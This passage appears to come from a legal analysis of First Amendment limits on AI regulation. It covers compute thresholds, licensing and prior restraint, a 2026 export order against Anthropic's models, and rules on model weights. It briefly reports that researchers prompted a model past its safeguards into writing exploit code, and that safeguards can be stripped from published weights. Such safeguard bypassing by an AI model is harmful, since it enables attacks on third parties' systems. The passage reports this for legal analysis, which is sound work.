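*Arcara* allows First Amendment scrutiny when a law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression or when conduct with a significant expressive element led to the penalty. A footnote makes the second condition a little easier to meet. There, the Court distinguished earlier cases about noisy demonstrations and religious leafleting, in which the conduct was "intimately related" to protected expression. Blackmun's dissent would have given the bookstore more protection because of the role bookstores play in free expression.

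*Arcara* doesn't settle a developer's claim, because training strongly affects the text a model later writes, while the prostitution in that case had nothing to do with selling books. The case helps the government most when a rule applies to computing in general. If a state limited the electricity that any large data center may use, training would slow down, but a developer would have no better First Amendment objection than a newspaper has to the minimum wage. The developer's claim would be stronger if the state regulated only computations that produce models for generating text and images.

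Even some supporters of stronger protection expect governments to win most of these cases. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* predicts that courts in 49 states would probably treat laws on how companies develop AI models as ordinary economic regulation. The exception is Montana, which protects computing by statute.

### Four rules based on the same number

Suppose a state adopts four rules based on the 10^26 line, and the developer of the trillion-parameter model challenges each of them.

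A compute threshold that only decides which developers a law covers imposes no duties by itself. A court would probably apply rational-basis review to the number, and the state would not have to prove that a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations is more dangerous than one trained with 9.6 × 10^25. Legislatures often draw rough lines like this, such as speed limits. A developer's main dispute would be about the duties that apply above the threshold. If one of those duties compels speech, a court would review it as compelled speech whether the law based its threshold on compute, revenue or number of employees.

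A duty to register a training run requires the developer to disclose information to the government. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report certain large training runs by foreign customers, along with details such as the customer's name and means of payment. Lu (2025) concludes in *Compute Monitoring* that a report of when a run took place and how much compute it used is probably factual and uncontroversial, so Zauderer review would apply and the duty would probably survive. Lawfare reports that most disclosure laws survive when courts apply that test. Lu expects stricter review if a company must also judge whether a model could help with malicious activity, or must write software to decrypt its customers' data.

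A challenger to a registration requirement for training runs might cite *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), in which the Supreme Court held that Texas could not require a union organizer to register before giving a recruiting speech. But unlike the organizer, a developer starting a training run is not about to address an audience. The comparison would be stronger if the developer had to wait for approval, because registration would then work as a license.

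A tax on training compute is the closest of the four to *Minneapolis Star*. A charge on every operation above 10^26 would fall on an input, exempt everyone below a high limit and collect from very few companies, as Minnesota's tax did. A court that regarded those companies as speakers would probably apply the test from that case, which is close to strict scrutiny. Under that test, a state that only wanted revenue would lose. If the court saw training as an industrial process, it would apply rational-basis review and uphold the tax.

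Later tax cases help both sides. In *Arkansas Writers' Project, Inc. v. Ragland* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a general-interest magazine that challenged a state tax, because the tax's exemptions depended on a magazine's subject matter. A tax on each computing operation would avoid that problem. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the Court let Arkansas tax cable television while exempting newspapers, partly because the tax applied to about 100 cable systems and did not depend on content. That reasoning would apply less well to a compute tax that only six companies paid.

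The state could make the tax legally safer by applying it to all large-scale computing, including weather forecasts and film animation. It could also charge developers only the cost of supervising them. In *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), the Court allowed a parade fee that covered the cost of administration and policing. New York and Illinois have a similar justification for making large developers pay a share of the regulator's costs.

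A cap that forbids training runs above 10^26 operations restricts developers most, because no filing or payment would make a larger run lawful. Scientific American's essay discusses such a cap in light of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Supporters could argue that a cap targets computation and affects artists only incidentally. Opponents could answer that people use generative models largely to produce prose, images and music, so limiting that expression would be one of the cap's main effects.

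If the court agreed with the opponents, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny through the O'Brien test, because the cap would apply regardless of what the developer wanted its model to write, much as New York City's volume control in *Ward* applied to every kind of music. The Supreme Court has shown particular concern about laws that close off an entire medium of expression, but developers could still train models below the cap and people could still use them.

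As with weights, the level of scrutiny could depend on which danger the legislature was targeting. A challenger could cite *Humanitarian Law Project* if legislators had said they feared the instructions larger models might give. Whatever its reason, the state would have to justify forbidding large models that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

Mark and Scher note that a court may consider whether limits on training are prior restraints. A flat cap does not fit that label well. In *Arcara*, the Court declined to call the bookstore's closure a prior restraint, partly because the order did not forbid the sale of any particular material. A cap likewise forbids no particular text. But if an official could grant exceptions to favored companies, the cap would start to resemble a licensing scheme. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* goes further and treats requiring special approval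 to use powerful computing as an infringement. That is an argument for new right-to-compute laws, since the First Amendment cases do not recognize a general right to compute.

### Whether a threshold singles out a few speakers

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms that build frontier systems. That is fewer than the 11 publishers that paid Minnesota's tax, and in *Minneapolis Star* the Supreme Court treated the small number as a separate constitutional flaw. A developer could therefore object that a threshold singles out a few speakers, even if the number of operations is unrelated to what they say.

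More developers should cross the compute threshold if it stays fixed. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), the training compute of frontier models has grown about four to five times a year over the past decade. At that rate, a developer whose largest training run uses a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about a year and a half. This would not help a state whose law also has a high revenue test.

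The state would do better to argue that the largest runs deserve special attention. *Minneapolis Star* did not rule out special treatment justified by something distinctive about the press. Minnesota said it had exempted small publishers to be fair, but it gave no comparable exemption to small businesses outside the press. A state can instead base a safety law on evidence that more training compute tends to produce more capable models.

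More recent cases support this answer. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a rule for cable operators because they controlled what reached their subscribers' televisions. The Court also applied intermediate scrutiny to the TikTok law because a foreign adversary could use its control of the app to collect Americans' data. It did so even though the law named a single company, which a compute threshold does not do.

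The state would have a much harder time defending a threshold it had chosen to punish someone. Louisiana once taxed advertising in newspapers with a weekly circulation above 20,000, which affected 13 of at least 124 publishers. All but one of the taxed papers opposed Senator Huey Long, who circulated a leaflet calling the measure "a tax on lying." The Supreme Court struck down the tax in *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936). In her *Arcara* concurrence, Justice O'Connor similarly warned against using a nuisance law as a pretext to close a bookstore because of the books it sold. A threshold chosen to single out one company because the governor disliked its chatbot's output would raise the same concern.

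### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan would replace compute thresholds with a test based on the company. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that some dangers come from how a company operates, for example if it protects its technical secrets poorly or fails to screen for employees who might sabotage its safety systems.

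They also argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's abilities. Shortly after the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it spends more computing time on a question. The company also released o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold.

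A compute threshold can survive rational-basis review even if it misses a model like o1-mini. Under intermediate scrutiny, the poor match between compute and danger would be evidence against the state. A cap on training compute would be the hardest rule to defend, because it would forbid a harmless large model while allowing a dangerous small one. A court could be more lenient toward a registration duty, since filing a form would be a small burden on the developer of a harmless model.

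Disagreements about what counts as training compute create a separate legal problem. Suppose the developer that stopped at 16 trillion tokens had also used another model to write some of the training text, which took 5 × 10^24 operations. Its total would be 1.01 × 10^26 operations if the law counted that work and 9.6 × 10^25 if it did not. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a developer should count computation lost when a training run fails and has to restart.

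In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting nearly all the compute a project uses, except free public resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. They warn that companies could otherwise leave out important parts of development. A statute that did not define which compute counts would be easier to challenge as unconstitutionally vague, and courts demand more clarity when a law affects speech.

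A spending test avoids disputes over how to count computing operations, but it could strengthen the objection that the law singles out certain companies. It selects companies by size, as Louisiana selected newspapers by circulation, so the state would need to explain why higher spending creates a special risk. It also would not change how courts review the duties the law imposes.

LawAI prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures, because officials can measure and verify compute. It recommends updating the thresholds as the technology changes. The three state laws already combine compute with revenue, applying their heaviest duties only to companies that meet both tests. A company with $10 billion in revenue that has never trained a model above the compute threshold therefore has none of those duties.

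## Licensing and government control over model release

A licensing law would require a developer to get an official's permission before releasing a model. If releasing a model counts as speech, that requirement is a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than almost any other restriction on speech. California, New York and Illinois do not require permission. The federal government required it of one company for 18 days in June 2026, and no judge ruled on whether it had the power to do that.

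### The presumption against prior restraints

A prior restraint keeps material from the public while officials and judges argue over whether it can be published. When a legislature instead makes it a crime to publish something, the public can still read it, and a prosecutor has to prove a case before anyone goes to prison.

Minnesota once allowed judges to shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. A judge closed Jay Near's *Saturday Press*, an antisemitic Minneapolis weekly, after it accused local officials of protecting gangsters. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4, reasoning that officials who thought the paper had libeled them could sue for damages instead. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes left room for exceptions, such as a wartime ban on publishing the sailing dates of troop ships.

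In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused, 6–3, citing "a heavy presumption" against prior restraints. Justice Potter Stewart believed that publishing some of the documents would be against the national interest, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." Several justices pointed out that Congress had never given the President power to block publication.

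In 1979 Robert Warren, a trial judge in Wisconsin, thought the government had met that standard in *United States v. Progressive*. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Warren blocked the article under the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government ask a court to stop the disclosure of nuclear weapons data. He feared that a mistake in the magazine's favor could lead to nuclear war. The appeals court never decided the case, because a Madison newspaper printed a letter with similar information and the government dropped the case.

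*Progressive* is the closest precedent for withholding a model that can explain how to build a weapon, but no other judge has to follow it. The government in that case objected to specific technical passages in one article, whereas a licensing requirement would hold back every answer a model could give, most of them on harmless subjects. A developer would argue that the government should restrict only the dangerous answers. Officials would reply that nobody can reliably separate them from the rest, since users keep finding ways around a model's safeguards.

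### What a permit scheme for speech must contain

The presumption against prior restraints allows some licensing, such as the parade permits that cities routinely require. The strictest conditions on licensing are the three from *Freedman v. Maryland*, on deadlines, court review and the censor's burden of proof. The Supreme Court imposed them because a person whose job is to censor may care less about free expression than a judge does.

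*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) added the requirement that licensing rules set definite standards. Lakewood let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on public property, on any terms the mayor thought necessary and reasonable. The *Plain Dealer* sued without applying for a permit. The Court ruled for the newspaper 4–3, citing the same dangers of hidden bias and self-censorship that Fletcher later saw in the encryption rules.

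In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), by contrast, the Court unanimously upheld a permit rule for park events of more than 50 people. Chicago's park officials had 14 days to decide, which they could extend by another 14. They could refuse only on listed grounds, such as unpaid damage from an earlier event, and had to give their reasons in writing. Organizers of rallies for legalizing marijuana argued that the officials should have to go to court to defend each refusal, as in *Freedman*. The Court disagreed because the officials never considered what anyone would say at a rally, and it held that a content-neutral permit scheme needs only adequate standards and effective court review.

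A license for AI models could be content-based or content-neutral, depending on what officials review. If they withhold permission because of what a model can explain to its users, they are judging content, as Maryland's film censors did, and the scheme would probably need all the *Freedman* safeguards. If they check only whether the developer has protected its computers against thieves, the scheme looks more like Chicago's park permits. The *Lakewood* requirement applies to both kinds of scheme, as long as the licensed activity is speech or is closely tied to it.

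### Why aircraft and drugs face no such rule

Ordinary product licensing works almost the opposite way. The Food and Drug Administration can take most of a year to review a new drug, and the manufacturer has to prove that it is safe and effective. Judges generally defer to the agency's scientists. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design. These rules raise no First Amendment problem because a pill or a wing conveys no ideas, and a court would review them under the rational-basis test. The chemists and engineers who design these products can still publish articles about them without a license.

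Sometimes the same person does licensed work and engages in protected speech. Christopher Lowe lost his registration as an investment adviser after several convictions, including one for stealing from a client, but kept publishing stock market newsletters, which the Securities and Exchange Commission tried to stop. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court avoided the First Amendment question by reading the statute to exempt newsletters for the general public. Three justices would have decided that question in Lowe's favor. They distinguished an adviser who manages a particular client's affairs from a publisher who addresses anyone willing to read.

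The same general-purpose model can power both agents that move clients' money or operate a power plant and a chatbot that answers the public's questions. Licensing the model for use in those agents would resemble licensing investment advisers or aircraft. Licensing it for use as a chatbot would be much more like licensing the investment newsletters in Lowe v. SEC. The government would therefore find it easier to defend permits for particular dangerous uses than a single permit for release.

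### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. It sold Fable to the general public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one.

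Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. He told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

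Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

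Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick restricted the models for all foreigners but cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on "interim controls" for emerging technology. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked him whether the department had followed the public notice process that goes with that provision. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the models back, and who would decide.

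The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had shown it only a narrow technique, which turned up minor, already known flaws. The company later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

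That reply helps only if the government has to show that a model adds to what attackers can already do. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts this approach with one that restricts any model with a sensitive ability, whatever other models can do. The second approach would be easier to administer, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer found no published standard showing developers which approach the department was using.

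### Whether access is an export

Under the "deemed export" rule, a company can export technology without sending it abroad, by releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the model's weights probably receives technology in this sense, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

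The department's own rules favor the customer. In 2016 it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It also excludes object code from the deemed-export rule, although a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay uses that exclusion to answer the department's likely argument about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a new model on them. If the chance of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why that chance should make a chatbot's reply one.

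In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein offers the government a different argument. The export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as technology. That would justify controlling particular answers, but to justify cutting off every foreign user, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The vote suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not already cover such use.

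### The protection for informational materials

To protect the exchange of ideas, Congress has limited some of the President's powers over foreign commerce. The Berman Amendment is part of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most economic sanctions. It bars the President from using that statute to restrict "informational materials" such as books, films and news reports. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

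The Harvard Law Review essay describes Fable and its answers as "arguably" informational materials, and one of Anthropic's customers made the same argument in court. But Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no equivalent of the Berman Amendment. The nearest substitute is the exemption for published software, which covers software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. Anthropic had sold access to Fable without publishing the software, so to apply the exemption, a judge would have had to treat a service open to hundreds of millions of people as a kind of publication.

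If using a model is speech, the First Amendment would apply to such an order regardless of what the statute says. Foreigners abroad could not have invoked the amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that they have no rights under the Constitution. Foreigners living in the United States have speech rights, as do the American customers who also lost access.

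If the order is viewed as a permit scheme for speech, it had none of the safeguards such a scheme needs. Lutnick published no standard for granting a license, and the requirement applied "until further notice." It was also doubtful that courts could review the order, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the result a mandatory preclearance regime with even less process than the voluntary framework it replaced.

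### How access returned and Legion's suit ended

The restrictions ended through negotiation. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the Mythos license requirement for a list of approved organizations, after his department had assessed the "diversion risks," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable was back online the next day.

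Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. Noqta (2026), a technology news site, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

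The only lawsuit that might have tested the order came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion sued in Washington on June 23 and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It challenged the order under the export statutes and also argued that the government had exceeded its emergency powers and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic did not join the suit.

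Legion dropped the case after access returned and before any ruling. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit was about whether an agency can shut off AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process," according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Courts usually dismiss a case as moot once the government withdraws the challenged order, but Legion might have been able to continue its suit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) the Supreme Court let a man pursue his suit over being put on the No Fly List even though the government had since removed him, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back. A power to restore the controls would have helped Legion make the same argument.

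No court has decided whether using a model over the internet is an export, whether the Commerce Department can restrict a model without public notice, whether the informational-materials exemption covers a language model, or whether a customer can object to a prior restraint on the developer. The law is no clearer than it was in June, and the department could send a similar letter to another company.

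### Requests that are hard to refuse

Officials can also delay a release without ordering anything. The Information reported that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of national security concerns, according to the blogger thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on June 26, the same day Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos.

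The Supreme Court considered a similar practice in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor withdrew the books. The Court held that this was in effect a system of prior restraints, because people do not lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threats.

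In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Court applied the same principle to Maria Vullo, a New York financial regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Vullo had offered to be lenient about an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. It considered Vullo's tone, her power over the insurer, whether the insurer would have felt threatened, and whether she had mentioned bad consequences.

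A request to delay a model could cross that line. Two weeks before GPT-5.6 came out, the government had forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two products within hours, so even a polite request would have put pressure on OpenAI. But OpenAI may have agreed because it shared the government's concerns, and a court would need evidence of what officials said. A customer who sued in OpenAI's place would also have to prove that the government caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users could not sue because they had not shown that federal pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, led to the removal of their posts.

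The rulings in *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* also rest on the premise that officials were suppressing speech. Nobody disputed that books and a gun group's advocacy were speech, but OpenAI would have to establish that releasing GPT-5.6 is speech before it could rely on either case.

### Anthropic's retaliation claim against the Pentagon

Anthropic has court rulings on a First Amendment claim that avoids that problem. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused a contract term allowing every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic argues that the real reason was its public statements about AI safety. It has been suing in two courts because the Pentagon made parallel designations under separate legal authorities.

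On August 27, 2026, a federal judge in California permanently barred the Trump administration from enforcing measures meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). The judge left open whether a company's limits on how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*).

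A month later, Anthropic lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Gregory Katsas explained that a plaintiff claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took a materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Anthropic had proved the first two, but he saw "no causal connection" between them, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon still included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025 and acted against it only when negotiations over the contract terms broke down. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on statutory grounds and did not reach the speech claim.

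Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general advocacy did not provoke the Pentagon, but it is less helpful for the final days. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the contract term in a public statement on February 26, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the exclusion the next day. Because the refusal and the speech came at the same time, the dates cannot show which one Hegseth was reacting to. In his post, he attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology," but he also complained at length about the contract.

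On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and let him skip the notice that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not acted on the petition by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably rehear the case.

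A developer that loses a license could bring the same kind of retaliation claim. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the June export order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Under Katsas's approach, though, the Commerce Department could point to the Amazon report as its real reason. Retaliation law is a check on a licensing official who holds a grudge, but the developer has to prove the grudge, usually long after the planned release date.

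### A licensing scheme with the safeguards

Both Anthropic and its critics in government have accepted that officials may sometimes need to stop a release. Amodei called for that power in an essay published days before Lutnick's letter, along with protection against political favoritism. A statute written to satisfy *Freedman* and *Lakewood* might work like this:

1. A developer applies before releasing a model above a set capability or compute threshold, and submits its test results.
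2. The agency may refuse only if testing shows that the model, with its safeguards on, gives substantially more help with a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack than tools the public already has. It may not consider the model's opinions or the developer's politics.
3. The agency has 30 days to decide, and if it misses the deadline the developer may release the model.
4. A refusal comes with written reasons, the evidence, and a description of any change that would lead to approval.
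5. If the developer doesn't accept the refusal, the agency has 14 days to go to court, where it must prove the danger. The judge can examine classified evidence in private.
6. The court rules within 60 days, or the developer may release the model.
7. The agency can suspend a model that is already public only in an emergency, and the suspension lapses after seven days unless a judge extends it.

The 14-day and 60-day limits come from *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), in which the Supreme Court read them into a customs law so that officials could keep seizing obscene imports. The 30 days would be harder to defend, since Chicago's park officials had at most 28. But a frontier model is harder to assess than a rally, and the agency could cite the weeks of safety testing that came before Fable's launch.

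Court review matters more in this scheme than the agency's independence, because the President cannot dismiss a judge who reviews a refusal to license a model. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the President can fire the heads of regulatory agencies at will. The lawyer Ben Rossen, whom thezvi quotes, concludes that Congress could not protect the leaders of an AI licensing commission from removal. A President could therefore dismiss an official who approved a disfavored company's model.

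A disputed application could take 104 days under these rules, longer than the 18 days for which Anthropic needed a license. But the developer would know the limit from the start and would not have to bargain for the model's release. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the agency would have lost, because weaker models already on the market could do the same thing. If Sacks was right about the cyberweapon, the agency could have proved it to a judge. The judge would still have to decide how serious and certain a danger must be to justify holding back a model. Justice Stewart's standard in the Pentagon Papers case would be very hard to meet with test results alone.

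## Weight security and limits on publishing weights

A government can control a model's weights without licensing the model's release, by requiring the developer to protect them from theft, forbidding the developer to publish them, or restricting their export. These rules affect speech differently because a publication ban overrules a developer that wants to share its weights, while a duty to prevent theft helps one that wants to keep them private. An export control can resemble a publication ban if it covers published weights, or a duty to prevent theft if it exempts them.

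### Protecting weights from theft

A developer that keeps its weights secret isn't trying to communicate them, so a duty to guard them doesn't stop it from saying anything. That would be true even if weights were speech. Novels are speech, but a law requiring publishers to lock up unreleased manuscripts would still let them print every one. The developer's objection would be to the cost of security, and under *Arcara* an ordinary business rule doesn't raise a First Amendment question merely because it leaves a company with less money for speaking.

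Many companies already have similar duties. Federal rules require hospitals to safeguard electronic health records and mortgage brokers to encrypt customer information. After hackers broke into the hotel chain Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009, the Federal Trade Commission sued the company over its weak security, and in 2015 the Third Circuit let the suit go ahead. Wyndham disputed the agency's authority and said it lacked fair notice of the standard, but its appeal did not rest on free speech. These duties mostly protect customers' data, whereas weights belong to the developer. A closer comparison is the federal requirement that nuclear plants defend their digital systems against cyberattack, which protects the public from what an intruder could do with the company's own equipment.

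The Commerce Department set a detailed security standard for model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required approved data centers abroad to keep the most advanced weights on dedicated devices in windowless server rooms, screen their staff, and have an outside assessor certify their security every year.

The rule also required operators to limit how fast data could leave through each interface to the rate needed for that interface's legitimate purpose. If the weights could still leak out within six months at that rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed channel, such as one that returns answers to prompts. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10^12 bytes. Six months is about 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, so the extra requirement would apply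 at about 125,000 bytes a second or more, a threshold slower than most home internet connections. A cap like this could slow the model's answers, but it applies regardless of their content.

A security mandate creates a speech problem if its wording also bars developers from deliberately publishing their weights, as a ban on letting any outsider obtain them would. The Diffusion Rule avoided this by stating that its security provisions did not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code." The three state laws avoid it by covering only unreleased weights.

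Sharing weights with selected researchers is a harder case. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. A duty strict enough to prevent such leaks might force a developer to let outside scientists use its model only on its own servers. That would burden some scientific exchange, so a court might apply intermediate scrutiny, but the state could cite the LLaMA leak as evidence that it needed the rule.

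### A ban on publishing dangerous models

Suppose a state bans publishing the weights of any model that, with its safeguards removed, can break into well-defended networks on its own or guide a layperson through making a mass-casualty weapon. A university laboratory wants to post such a model so that colleagues can study how it works, and a court accepts that the First Amendment covers the posting. A company offering the same weights for running a cheap chatbot might lose before the court reached the questions below, because the court might find that the First Amendment doesn't cover that posting.

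The court would next ask whether the ban is content-neutral. Following *Corley*, it would treat the cyberattack part as content-neutral, because the state objects to what the weights make computers do. The weapons part is harder to defend as content-neutral, because the danger depends on someone reading the model's instructions. Unlike the customers in *Vartuli*, who were supposed to follow a program's trading signals without thinking, someone making a pathogen must use judgment at many steps. The laboratory would therefore cite *Humanitarian Law Project* and ask for a stricter test. A careful legislature would put the two dangers in separate clauses, so that one could survive if a court struck down the other.

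If the court applies the O'Brien test, it would consider the four conditions in turn:

1. **Government power.** States may regulate dangerous products. The laboratory might object that a file posted in California reaches every state, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork, which mostly affected farms elsewhere.
2. **An important interest.** Preventing mass deaths clearly qualifies. Salib and his co-authors point out in Lawfare that the Court has accepted much less, including the prevention of petty crime. The state must also show that the danger is real and that the ban would reduce it. The capability test helps, because every model it covers has demonstrated the danger.
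3. **No connection to suppressing expression.** The ban applies whatever the laboratory believes and whatever opinions the model expresses. The weapons clause is again the weaker part.
4. **No greater restriction than necessary.** A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block abusive users or withdraw the model. It loses that control once it publishes the weights, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out. Users can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, so a rule that merely required safeguards would work less well.

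The laboratory could still publish its paper, training code and test results, and let the public use the model through a website. Its best argument is that other researchers can't check claims about the model's internal workings without the weights. The state could answer most of that objection by letting qualified researchers examine the weights in a secure facility. If the law made that exception, the cyberattack clause would probably survive, and so would the weapons clause if the court applied the same test.

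### A ban on publishing any large model

If the state banned publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the ban would be easier to classify as content-neutral, because nobody would have to examine what the model can say or do. It should also meet the first three O'Brien conditions, though the state would need evidence that models above the threshold are usually dangerous.

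The fourth condition is the problem because, like a cap on training compute, the ban covers harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones, such as a specialized model that is good at designing toxins. The developer of a large translation model cannot get an exemption even if extensive testing finds nothing dangerous in it.

The state could reply that operations are simple to count, while experts disagree about what safety tests prove. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense of a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. The law was content-neutral, but the state had to show that narrower measures would fail, not just that a fixed line was easier to enforce. *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994) also helps the laboratory. A Missouri suburb had banned nearly all signs at homes, including a resident's small antiwar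 sign in a window. The Court assumed that the ban did not favor any message, but struck it down because it closed off a whole medium of expression.

The state's better argument is that tests can miss a dangerous ability, and nobody can recall published weights when someone discovers it later. That might justify a temporary ban on publishing the weights of models far larger than any researchers have studied, but it is a weak reason for a permanent ban at a compute threshold that many developers have already passed. A court that applied intermediate scrutiny would therefore be more likely to strike down the compute ban than the capability ban, although the compute ban is more clearly content-neutral. If the court decided that weights are not speech, both bans would almost certainly survive.

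### What SB 1047 would have done

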